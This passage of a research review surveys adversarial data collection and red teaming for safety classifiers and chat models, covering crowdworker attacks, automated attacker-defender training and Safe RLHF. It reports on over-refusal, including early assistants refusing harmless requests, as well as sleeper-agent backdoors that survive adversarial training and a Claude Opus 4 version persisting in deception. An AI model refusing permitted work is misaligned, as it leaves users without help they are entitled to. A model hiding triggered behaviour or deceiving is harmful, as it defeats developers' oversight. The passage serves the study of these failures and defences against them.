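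| Standard | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |

The zeros follow from how the team chose the messages. A message entered the adversarial collection only if the original classifier had marked it as safe, so this classifier missed every offensive message in the adversarial tests. From the second round on, the message also had to get past the most recently retrained classifier, which explains the other two zeros. The zeros also lower the all-rounds scores of the classifiers with one or two rounds of adversarial data, so the gap between 40.6 and 41.8 is not evidence that one round of adversarial data is worse than three rounds of standard data.

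The fair comparison is between the two classifiers with three rounds of data, because nobody selected test messages to fool either of them. On all the adversarial messages, the adversarially trained classifier scored 67.6 and the standard one scored 41.8, which is a large difference given that the three rounds added 3,000 messages to 115,000 comments.

The round 3 tests also provide a little evidence about later attacks. The classifier trained on only one round of adversarial data caught 22 of the 100 offensive messages in that test, while the classifier trained on three rounds of standard data caught 8. The test was probably harder for the one-round classifier because workers had written the messages to beat a successor trained on all the same data and more. Some of what the one-round classifier learned from the first round's attacks evidently carried over to attacks written two rounds later.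 But it still missed most of them, and even the classifier trained on all three rounds caught only half of the round 3 messages.

About 18% of the standard messages contained profanity, compared with 1% to 3% in each adversarial round. In a blind comparison of 100 messages of each kind, annotators found more negation, figurative language and reliance on world knowledge in the adversarial ones. The standard task, which asked people for offensive messages, had mostly produced insults that an existing classifier could recognise from a few words.

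A stricter experiment found a similar benefit in question answering. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. Everyone read the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, wrote five questions about each passage and marked the answers in the text. One group tried to fool BERT, an early language model fine-tuned to answer questions, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present. Random assignment matters because people who enjoy tricking a model may also write different questions when they are not trying to trick it. The project involved 741 question writers, took seven months and cost about $50,000.

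All three groups received base pay of 75 cents for five questions, but workers in the adversarial groups earned another 15 cents for each question that the model got wrong, so they could double their pay. Because the adversarial method introduced the model and the bonus together, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained several models on equal numbers of questions from each source and tested them on three adversarial question sets that another research team had collected earlier. For RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, they added about 11,300 new questions to the 23,100 already in its training data. RoBERTa's share of exactly correct answers on the three sets was 6.2 to 9.3 percentage points higher when the added questions had fooled BERT than when they were standard questions. Other people had written the test questions, partly to fool other models,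 so the benefit extended beyond the workers who wrote the training questions and the model they had tried to fool.

The gains still depended on which model the workers were trying to fool. RoBERTa gained less, about 3 points on average, when the questions came from workers who had tried to fool ELECTRA. ELECTRA gained nothing on these sets from the questions that had fooled it.

### Performance on other inputs

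On standard messages, Dinan and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier scored 83.7, below the standard classifier's 88.0, because its precision was lower, although its recall was higher. It caught 275 of the 300 offensive messages in the standard test, while the standard classifier caught 256, so it missed 43% fewer. But it also flagged about 82 of the 2,700 harmless messages, roughly three times as many as the standard classifier, which flagged about 26.

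Which classifier is better depends on how harmful missed offensive messages are relative to false alarms, and a single F1 score does not show that trade-off. A cost model that made the same errors as the adversarially trained classifier would miss less harm but could cause more over-refusal. Part of the difference between the classifiers may come from their cut-offs rather than their training data. Dinan and colleagues adjusted each classifier's cut-off to suit its own kind of validation messages, and a lower cut-off would also have let the standard classifier catch more offensive messages, with more false alarms. The reported figures do not separate the effect of better recognition of offensive language from that of a lower threshold for flagging it.

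Kaushik and colleagues tested generalisation much more broadly, on 12 question-answering datasets from other sources, including biomedical articles, news stories and school textbooks. Adversarial data usually did worse. When BERT was trained only on the new questions, it did significantly better on nine of the 12 datasets after training on standard questions than after training on adversarial ones, which had fooled BERT. On six of those nine, the difference was more than 10 points. On the biomedical questions, for example, BERT answered 35.1% exactly right after training on standard questions and 23.5% after training on adversarial ones.

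The results with the original data included are closer to what Ouyang and colleagues proposed. Kaushik and colleagues trained these models on two versions of the adversarial data. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT, while the other was a random sample of all the questions the same group had written, including those BERT had answered correctly. The table shows how RoBERTa's percentage of exactly correct answers changed, compared with adding the same number of standard questions. The averages are simple means over the published results.

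| Test questions | Adding only questions that fooled BERT | Adding a random sample of adversarially written questions |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, written against RoBERTa | +9.1 | +8.5 |
| Adversarial, written against BERT | +9.3 | +9.1 |
| Adversarial, written against an older model | +6.2 | +7.2 |
| 12 other datasets, average | −5.5 | −0.7 |
| 12 other datasets, worst result | −10.3 | −5.4 |
| 12 other datasets, best result | +3.1 | +6.3 |

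Training on questions that had fooled BERT gave worse results on 11 of the 12 datasets than training on standard questions. The exception was DROP, whose creators had also collected it adversarially. Adding the questions that fooled BERT to the original training data also lowered RoBERTa's performance on 10 of the 12 datasets.

Training on the random sample kept all of the benefit on adversarial questions and lost much less elsewhere. BERT showed a similar pattern, losing an average of about 6 points after training on the fooling questions and about 2 after training on the random sample. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. This suggests that developers should label and keep failed attacks as well as successful ones, although the study did not test this on harmful requests.

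One reason for the losses is that workers learned which questions were likely to fool the model. In sets of roughly 1,130 questions each, Kaushik and colleagues found that 148 standard questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so people asked for them less often. Bowman and Dahl worried about this kind of narrowing in tests, but here it occurred in training data.

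Selecting only successful attacks can also increase the share of mislabelled questions. The experiment counted a question as fooling BERT when BERT's answer overlapped too little with the answer the worker had marked. If the worker had marked the wrong words, a correct answer from BERT could be counted as wrong. Suppose 5% of all questions are mislabelled, and BERT gets 20% of the correctly labelled ones wrong. Nearly all the mislabelled questions will count as successes, so they will make up about a fifth of the successful set.

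Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about 20% of the questions and discarded all work from those who made too many errors, which would reduce this problem but not remove it. One of their published examples of a question that fooled the model is "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which asks for two things when the format allows one answer. They did not measure how much faulty questions contributed to the losses, so this explanation is plausible but untested. It would also apply to data on harmful outputs, since a contractor looking for failures has a reason to label a borderline answer harmful.

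The losses appeared on test questions unlike those in the original training data. On questions similar to that data, RoBERTa scored 72.6 with the fooling questions added and 73.0 with the standard ones. The original 23,100 examples seem to have preserved performance on these familiar questions, so a developer who tested only on them would have missed the losses.

### Repeating the search for 20 rounds

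Kaushik and colleagues collected one round of questions against models that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues thought that many more rounds might overcome the poor results on ordinary inputs. If the model improves after each round, old tricks stop working and people have to find new ones, so the data should gradually cover more of the task.

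Running 20 rounds on a whole task would have been slow and expensive, so the team limited the task to ten paragraphs from old books. Crowdworkers wrote statements that each paragraph either did or did not imply. One group wrote statements with no model present. Another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. Each group produced 550 statements a day for 20 rounds. Other workers checked every statement, and the team kept about 7,000 from each group after discarding those with disputed labels. The team also kept statements that had failed to fool the model, so its adversarial data resembles Kaushik and colleagues' random sample more than the set of successful attacks.

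The team and five other researchers wrote 1,000 new test statements about the same ten paragraphs without using a model, then dropped 21 whose labels were unclear. Models trained on standard data did best on this test for the first four rounds. Their improvement then slowed, and models trained on adversarial data overtook them. By round 20, the model trained on data from the continually updated process reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the standard model. Human accuracy was 93.2%.

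The early rounds are consistent with Kaushik and colleagues' finding that a modest amount of adversarial data can be worse than the same amount of standard data. The later rounds show that this disadvantage need not last. Wallace and colleagues estimate that each adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one, but they judged adversarial data better value because standard data had largely stopped helping.

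Updating the model contributed to the gain. Data from workers attacking a fixed model also beat standard data by the end, but by less. These workers wrote statements that were slightly more alike than those written with no model, and they fooled the fixed model about as often in the last rounds as in the first. When the model kept changing, workers succeeded less often over time and wrote longer, more varied statements. So workers do tend to reuse successful tricks, but retraining the model between rounds can counteract this.

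The question-answering study also collected far fewer examples per passage. Kaushik and colleagues' set of questions that fooled BERT had between three and four per passage, whereas Wallace and colleagues ended up with about 700 training statements per paragraph. Matching that density over the 10,000 passages from which Kaushik and colleagues' workers wrote questions would take about seven million examples. A few thousand examples would cover even less of what people might ask a model that answers requests on any subject.

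The test was also limited to the paragraphs that the models had trained on. When Wallace and colleagues tried their final models on two outside datasets, the three kinds of training data gave similar results, and none improved much on the starting model. Adversarial data therefore did no visible harm outside the ten paragraphs, unlike in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment. Since none of the data helped much, this is weak evidence about which method generalises more widely. Ten paragraphs may have been too few to teach a model anything that transfers.

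Wallace and colleagues found that, given enough rounds, adversarial data can beat standard data on inputs that nobody wrote to fool a model, as long as those inputs concern familiar material. Their study leaves open whether the same holds for unfamiliar material, where Kaushik and colleagues had earlier found the losses. Wallace and colleagues suggested that collecting data this way over many more paragraphs might produce a more generally robust model, and called for experiments on other tasks and more texts.

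The measured improvement may also overstate the benefit. The researchers made their test difficult, and difficult statements may resemble adversarial training data more than everyday ones do. They found the same ordering on a separate set of statements held back from all three groups, but two of those groups had been trying to fool a model. When they trained a newer model on the same data, the advantage over standard data was smaller, at 85.8% accuracy against 83.1%, or about 16% fewer errors.

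### Measuring robustness by the time an attack takes

As a model becomes more reliable, its failures get harder to count because an ordinary test may reveal almost none. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research therefore measured how long people needed to find a failure. They chose a simple kind of harm. A language model added one sentence to short pieces of fan fiction, and a classifier had to reject any sentence in which a character was injured.

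Ziegler and colleagues trained a first classifier on ordinary continuations of stories selected because injuries were more likely in them. They then added three kinds of adversarial example. Contractors wrote about 1,500 by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce about 12,500 more, and contractors wrote a further 4,900 with an editing tool. The tool highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its injury score. To keep the comparison fair, the team removed an ordinary example for every adversarial one they added, so each classifier trained on 166,210 examples.

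Contractors then attacked the classifiers again. With the tool, the average time to find a failure rose from 13 minutes for the first classifier to 26 for the one trained on all the adversarial data. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44. The 44-minute estimate is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes, but even the low end is well above 20. In the main experiment, each contractor attacked a randomly chosen classifier each day without knowing which one it was, so differences in skill between contractors should not explain the result.

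These times measure how long a particular group of people, using particular methods, takes to find a failure. Doubling the time per failure halves the number the same people can find in a given period. Ten contractors using the tool for eight hours would find about 370 failures in the first classifier and about 185 in the final one. That drop would matter to an attacker who needs a steady supply of new failures, but much less if one failure is enough or if people can share and reuse the ones they find.

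Ziegler and colleagues separately tested how often the classifier fails in normal use, which search time also does not measure. Of the 100,033 ordinary continuations they used, 2,447 contained an injury. The first and final classifiers each missed two of these, and an intermediate version missed three.

These counts rule out a large loss of reliability on ordinary stories, but they can't show whether reliability improved. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so one classifier could be several times as reliable as another without the test detecting it. The first classifier was already so accurate on ordinary continuations that detecting any gain would have required a much larger test.

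Much of that accuracy came from a very strict cut-off. The classifiers rejected any continuation with an injury score above about 0.2%, which excluded about a quarter of the harmless ones. This did little harm in this task, because the language model could keep writing new sentences until one passed, and human judges rated the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. But an assistant that turned down a quarter of harmless requests would be far less useful. Ziegler and colleagues said that more work was needed to find out whether such strict filtering suits open-ended writing in general.

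Bowman and Dahl had warned that, with adversarial tests, retraining could just replace old mistakes with new ones. The attacks provided some evidence against this. Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well against the earlier versions, so adversarial training had not created most of its remaining failures. The final classifier also caught many of the examples that had fooled the earlier versions.

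### Attacks of a new kind

The contractors' later successes tended to be milder. Against the final classifier, they often submitted text in which the injury was ambiguous or indirect, such as a sentence implying that a character's father had already died. A researcher also rated ten examples per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and found those that fooled the adversarially trained versions somewhat less severe. This could mean serious failures had become rare.

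But when Ziegler and colleagues attacked the classifiers themselves with the same tool, they found more serious failures, including direct descriptions of injury, partly because they used different strategies from the contractors, they thought. The 26-minute figure therefore depended on who was searching. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, a September 2022 post, the team wrote that they had originally aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury. Adversarial training had made failures harder to find, but had not come close to that aim.

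Dinan and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they changed the form of the attack. Over their three rounds, crowdworkers' average score in the game fell from 4.56 points out of 5 to 1.6. When the team then asked the workers to continue part of a conversation with something offensive, the average rose to 2.89, although the workers now faced the classifier trained on all three rounds. In a conversation, a message that is harmless by itself can be offensive, such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" in reply to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves.

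Collecting more single messages would not have fixed this, because a classifier that receives only the last message lacks the information it needs. Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 attacks of the new kind and trained further classifiers on them. Classifiers that also received the earlier conversation scored up to 66.4 on new examples, while the best classifier given only the final message scored 59.0. The improvement required a new search for attacks and a change to the classifier's input, and the team knew to do both only because they had thought to test whole conversations.

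## Adversarial prompts in the training of chat models

Adversarial data for a classifier only has to teach it to recognise harm, but a chat model must also learn from such data how to respond well to hostile prompts. Three research projects in 2022 relied mainly on people to collect this data, and more recent ones use a language model to write the attacks. Most of these experiments compare training with adversarial data to training without it, rather than to training on an equal amount of standard data. They therefore isolate the effect of adversarial collection less cleanly than the classifier and question-answering studies did.

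### Choosing the more harmful response

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant built at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and saw two possible responses at each turn. In one task they asked for help and chose the more helpful response. In the other, called red teaming, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Conversations with the first models alone yielded about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. The team trained a reward model on both kinds, treating the less harmful response in each red-teaming pair as the better one, and then trained the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

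A reward model trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on red-teaming comparisons, and vice versa, presumably because helpfulness labels tended to favour compliance and red-teaming labels tended to favour refusal. Reward models trained on a mixture learned to handle both kinds, and larger ones did so more easily. Crowdworkers found it far easier to provoke harmful outputs from an assistant trained only for helpfulness than from one trained for both. This supports adding labelled examples of harm, but it does not show that people had to find those examples adversarially.

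Bai and colleagues came to regret asking workers to choose the more harmful response. The chosen response became part of the conversation, so each conversation moved towards worse behaviour. After the first turn, the assistant never learned sophisticated replies to harmful requests, such as explaining the harm and trying to talk the user out of it. The team had wanted workers to be able to exploit the model fully, but they advised others to have workers choose the better response. But in early versions of the experiment, some workers were confused by having to provoke harm while picking the least harmful response, and they often made mistakes.

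The same data encouraged over-refusal. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well on most hostile prompts. Many earlier versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores could still rise. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

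The team scored the assistant on held-out prompts from the same red-teaming dataset that supplied the training data. They also ran the reward model on another group's collection of conversations with different chatbots. It gave significantly lower scores to responses labelled as harmful, so some of what it had learned generalised. But it completely failed to detect that a well-written answer about American elections, which Anthropic researchers had composed by hand, was subtly misleading.

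Nearly all the red-teaming comparisons came from the earliest models. When Bai and colleagues later began updating the assistant about once a week, they collected 22,000 new helpfulness comparisons and no new red-teaming ones. So their project did not test the repeated search that had worked in Wallace and colleagues' experiment.

### Model size and resistance to attack

The same company released 38,961 red-team attacks with Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The 324 crowdworkers talked to randomly assigned models without knowing which one they had. There were four types of model, each in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

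| Type of model | How it worked | Change in harmlessness score with size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model shown one example conversation | None |
| Prompted | The same model shown 14 examples of good behaviour | None |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 responses and a reward model kept the two least harmful | None |
| RLHF | Reinforcement learning against the same reward model | Harder to attack |

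Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall, although the RLHF model matched their harmlessness score at the largest size. Ganguli and colleagues thought these models often avoided harm by being evasive. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones, even though earlier tests with fixed prompts had found that prompting made models less toxic. Tests with fixed prompts can evidently miss weaknesses that people find in conversation.

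The improvement with size is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it shows up in an automatic harmlessness score, while the workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size. The score came from the same kind of reward model used to train the RLHF models, so some of the gain could come from their learning to score well on such models. The larger policies also learned from larger reward models, because the team matched the two in size. The workers' ratings are not a firm standard either. When reviewers judged the same conversations, their agreement on how successful an attack had been was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

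The test attacks came from the same crowd and interface as the reward model's training data, and about 50 people supplied roughly 80% of all attacks. Some workers repeatedly filled in a template because they were paid for each completed set of conversations. The collection included no requests for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on code. The researchers also attacked the RLHF model themselves and found that it would produce offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character. The released data did not include this kind of attack.

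### Sparrow's separate rules

Open-ended instructions let workers reuse attacks they already know. To direct the attacks, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chat model with 70 billion parameters that could search the web. The rules included bans on threatening statements and financial advice. Each participant saw one rule, tried to make the model break it, and then judged whether it had.

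A rule model learned from these judgements to predict the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule. A separate reward model predicted which responses people preferred. Reinforcement learning maximised the sum of the two scores after rescaling them to comparable ranges. Sparrow therefore had a separate measure of harm, much like a cost model, but its weight was fixed and no limit on harm was stated.

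After Sparrow was trained, participants got it to break the targeted rule in 8% of conversations. They succeeded more often with the original model, which had only a written prompt as guidance. A version trained only to imitate approved responses also broke the targeted rule less often than the original.

Glaese and colleagues also trained simplified versions, without web search, to separate the effects of the data and the reward. Training only for people's preferences made responses more popular but increased rule-breaking. Adding adversarial conversations to the prompts used in reinforcement learning reduced rule-breaking, and so did adding the rule model's score to the reward. Using both gave the lowest rate, and people still strongly preferred the result to the original model. Of the three projects from 2022, this one comes closest to testing the two InstructGPT suggestions together,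 although it did not use constrained optimisation. The results suggest that adversarial prompts and a separate measure of harm make distinct contributions.

Training did not improve Sparrow's performance on the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice or legal advice, despite plentiful data on the other rules. The team had collected less data on these five to protect participants' well-being. They also suspected that web searches supplied convincing support for bad answers, and that people who had never done the rule-breaking task sometimes preferred responses that broke a rule. The final tests used the same rule-breaking task as the training data, so the 8% figure measures resistance to familiar kinds of attack.

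### Training an attacker alongside the defender

Automated methods train one model to attack and another to defend, so that the attacks change along with the defender. Li and Song (2027), in *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning*, describe one such method, called MACE, which developed from an earlier preprint on a system called ACE-Safety. The attacker and defender start as copies of the same open model, and the training requests come from three public collections of harmful prompts. Each round works as follows:

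1. The attacker rewrites a harmful request using one of eight broad kinds of disguise, and the defender answers it.
2. A third model, GPT-4, scores the harmfulness of the answer and how well the rewritten request keeps its original meaning. If the average of the two scores is below 8 out of 10, the attacker can build on that rewrite with another. A search procedure tries up to 50 rewrites per request, in chains of up to eight, and favours the kinds of disguise that have worked before.
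3. Both models then train by reinforcement learning. The attacker earns reward for harmful answers to requests that keep their meaning, and the defender earns reward for harmless, responsible answers.
4. The next round's training data combines three groups of attacks. These are new attacks on the current defender, the newest attacker's attempts against the previous defender, and older attacks that still work after the defender's update.

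Li and Song ran four rounds, which took about six hours on eight high-end processors for a model with 7 billion parameters. They used the search records to decide how much each example should count. If an attack on a request succeeded in a fraction $S/N$ of attempts and took $L$ successive rewrites, its difficulty was

$$d = 1 - \frac{S}{NL}$$

An attack that works in eight of ten attempts after one rewrite has a difficulty of 0.2, while one that works in two of ten after four rewrites has a difficulty of 0.95. The defender gets more credit for a good answer to a difficult attack and a heavier penalty for a bad answer to an easy one. The formula is only a rule of thumb, as Li and Song acknowledge, because a chain of eight rewrites counts as difficult even if it always works.

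The defenders were tested against three published attack methods that the training loop had not used. The underlying requests were new but came from the same three collections as the training requests. Across four models, average attack success fell from 65.1% without a defence to 8.8%. It averaged 11.9% against the strongest rival defence and 19.0% against an earlier method that also used several rounds of adversarial training.

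Other attacks succeeded more often. Unusual disguises that were not separate items in MACE's list worked 15.0% of the time, another published attack method 16.2%, and MACE's own final attacker 17.5% on held-out requests. As with Ziegler and colleagues' classifier, the result depends on who is attacking. The main success measure can also overstate how well attacks work. It averages a judge's verdict on harm with a simple check for standard refusal phrases, so a harmless answer that lacks such a phrase can still count as a partial success.

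### Why the attacks should keep changing

Game theory gives one reason for letting both the attacker and the defender adapt. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) treats red teaming as a zero-sum game between the two. A reward model gives the defender a positive score for a good, safe answer, zero for a plain refusal and a negative score for an unsafe answer.

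At equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy. The defender can always refuse, so its average score must be at least zero. If some prompt produced a negative score, the attacker could gain by sending it every time, so no such prompt can exist and every answer must be safe.

The proof depends on reaching an exact equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the reward model. If the reward model overlooks a kind of harm, training doesn't reward the attacker for eliciting it or the defender for avoiding it. Real training also uses a limited attacker and additional rewards, so the theorem is a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that any trained model is safe.

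In the experiments, a single model alternated between attacking and defending. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained another copy to defend against a fixed set of attacks. Both copies also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their fluency. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the results were as follows:

| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained on changing attacks |
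|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Successful attacks, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

During training, the attacker rewrote requests from WildJailbreak, so that test shares a source with the training data, while the others do not. Training against changing attacks rather than fixed ones reduced the attack success rate by about a quarter on WildJailbreak and HarmBench and by a third on WildGuardTest, but made no difference on DAN. The benefit therefore extended to some, but not all, of the tests from other sources.

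Liu and colleagues also used three methods that adapt their attacks to the model. The attack success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% for a method that repeatedly refines a single prompt, from 17.0% to 10.5% for another single-prompt method, and only from 76% to 66% for a method that spreads an attack over several conversational turns. Each round of the training game had one attack and one reply, so attacks over longer conversations were new to the model, as they had been to Dinan and colleagues' classifier.

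Automated attackers, like human ones, can come to rely on a few tactics. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, but no tactic accounted for more than 30% when both sides kept training. Li and Song similarly found that freezing MACE's attacker made the final defender weaker. But training both sides may not be enough to keep the attacks varied. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich (2026) trained attackers at Microsoft against single replies and longer conversations, then updated attacker and defender in alternation. Their defenders reached competitive safety without losing general usefulness, but the attacks still tended to become less diverse during training. The three projects used different training algorithms and reward designs, so it is unclear what kept Liu and colleagues' attacks varied.

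### The cost in refused harmless requests

If an attacker is rewarded only for eliciting harmful answers, the defender can do well against it by refusing every request. Some adversarial methods produce models that come close to doing this. Liu and colleagues tested one that disturbs a model's internal activations during training instead of changing its prompts. It nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 94.8% to 55.2% for a Qwen model. Both models would score very highly on a safety measure that ignored harmless requests.

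Half the requests in their own game were harmless. The attacker rewrote these to look suspicious and earned reward if the defender refused. It therefore searched for unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. The Llama model trained this way still answered about 95% of harmless XSTest requests.

However, including harmless requests did not always prevent the problem. Before training, the same Llama model answered 98.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests. After training, it answered 93.6% with a private reasoning step before each reply, but only 52.8% without one.

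Those models had already undergone safety training, so most of them could already refuse some harmful requests. Another test started from a version of Llama with its safety training removed, which is closer to InstructGPT's situation. Training reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 99.1% to 24.0%, but it also reduced the share of harmless, suspicious-looking requests that the model answered from 99.2% to 80.6%. Teaching a model to refuse almost from scratch seems to cause more refusals of harmless requests than improving the refusals it already makes.

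MACE kept refusals of harmless requests fairly low even though all its training requests were harmful. The next table shows the average success of the three main attack methods and the share of harmless requests refused for the three models that Li and Song tested on both.

| Model | Successful attacks, before | Successful attacks, after | Harmless requests refused, before | Harmless requests refused, after |
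|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 85.3% | 9.4% | 46.6% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 16.0% | 6.6% | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 77.8% | 9.1% | 15.0% | 16.9% |

Refusals rose by at most about two percentage points, compared with about three to five points for the best rival defence on the same models. The starting rates were high because the tests use harmless requests chosen to expose over-refusal, so everyday users would presumably meet refusals less often. Li and Song's reward for responsible answers may have helped limit the increase, since GPT-4 could score constructive guidance higher than a bare refusal. Bai and colleagues' labels had seldom made that distinction.

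### Fixed answers and memorised wording

A developer can train a model on the same adversarial prompts using either prewritten answers or answers that the model produces during training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. Their training data paired each plain harmful request with a disguised version of it. The original model usually refused the plain request, and they aimed to make it treat the disguised one the same way.

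The usual method records the model's refusals of the plain requests and trains it to reproduce them when it sees the disguised ones. Han and colleagues instead let the model write its own response to each disguised request. A frozen copy of the original model then scored that response as if it were replying to the plain request. For the token $y_t$ at each position, training reduced the difference

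$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_T$ is the frozen copy, $\tilde{x}$ is the disguised request, $x$ is the plain one and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. Suppose the disguise leads the model to start complying with a word that it gives a probability of 0.6, while the frozen copy, responding to the plain request, gives that word a probability of 0.01. The difference is $\log 60$, or about 4.1, so training pushes the word's probability down strongly.

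Both methods used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench for training. On another 100 requests from the same collection, disguised in the same style, both almost eliminated successful attacks, whereas the three original models had failed on 32% to 38% of the requests. Han and colleagues then trained a new attacker against each finished model. These attackers succeeded on an average of 97% of the held-out cases when the target had no defence, and on almost none when the target had trained on its own responses.

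The paper gives inconsistent failure rates for the models trained on recorded answers. The average is 5% in the detailed results, but the abstract implies 13% and the introduction gives 87%. Training on the model's own responses did better by all three figures, though the advantage could be anywhere from small to enormous. If the detailed results are right, even training on recorded answers gave considerable protection against an attacker that the models had never encountered.

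Han and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation. They think a model trained to copy fixed answers learns the surface features of its training examples, so it generalises poorly when the wording changes. The results of the adaptive attacks fit this explanation but do not show directly what the models learned. The losses in other abilities are clearer. After copying recorded refusals, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters scored below 10% on general tests of science, instruction-following and mathematics, and refused harmless requests far more often. Training the model on its own responses preserved much more of its ability.

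Unlike Liu and colleagues' comparison, which concerns fixed attacks, the experiment concerns fixed answers, because both methods used a fixed set of disguised prompts. The InstructGPT proposal did not specify whether to use adversarial cases as demonstrations or as prompts for reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues' results favour training the model on its own responses to such prompts, since it then receives feedback on the mistakes it makes. However, they did not compare their method with RLHF, and it works only when the model already responds well to the undisguised request.

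### When training hides a behaviour

A search for bad behaviour may never find a failure with a very specific trigger, and adversarial training could make it even harder to find. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues studied this possibility with "sleeper agents", models they trained to misbehave only when a trigger was present. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the planted behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour.

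A trigger for misbehaviour can be as ordinary as the current year appearing in a model's instructions. Suppose a model misbehaves when its instructions give a particular year, and also on some prompts that resemble this trigger. Red teamers who don't know the trigger find only the similar prompts. Training penalises misbehaviour on those prompts, but the model can avoid the penalty by misbehaving only when given the exact year. The red teamers would then find no misbehaviour, although the exact year would still trigger it.

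The main objection is that the researchers planted the behaviour. Their experiment does not show that ordinary training would create such a trigger, or that accidental failures would be as persistent. InstructGPT's obedience to harmful instructions, for example, did not depend on a secret trigger. But because the researchers knew the trigger, they could check whether the behaviour remained, whereas the developer of an ordinary model has only the results of the search. The finding is therefore better evidence about the limits of testing after adversarial training than about how often hidden behaviour occurs.

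*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* also cites a case without a planted trigger. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes persisted in a deception when questioned about it. This does not answer the objection, because persistence within a conversation is different from persistence through further training.

Later work has looked for planted behaviour inside the model instead of trying to provoke it. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares several types of sparse autoencoder for detecting such behaviour. These tools break a network's internal activity into simpler features, and could in principle reveal a trigger that no red teamer had guessed. However, detecting a planted behaviour would not show that adversarial training can remove it.

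## Safe RLHF: an experiment that used both remedies

Sparrow's developers combined adversarial conversations with a separate measure of harm, but they gave it a fixed weight. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues at Peking University set a limit on harm instead. Starting in the second of three training rounds, they also attacked their own model and added prompts from the successful attacks to its training data. Safe RLHF therefore used both remedies that Ouyang and colleagues suggested. It produced a much safer model, but the experiment does not separate the effects of the two remedies.

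The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions using 52,000 examples. It was suitable because it gave both harmful and harmless responses, sometimes to the same prompt. The three rounds of training produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Annotators first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violations, financial crime and self-harm, and labelled the response safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

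One of the paper's examples is a request for help with becoming a serial killer. A response that offers advice ranks higher on helpfulness, while a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. An annotator limited to one overall preference would have to decide which quality mattered more, and annotators might disagree.

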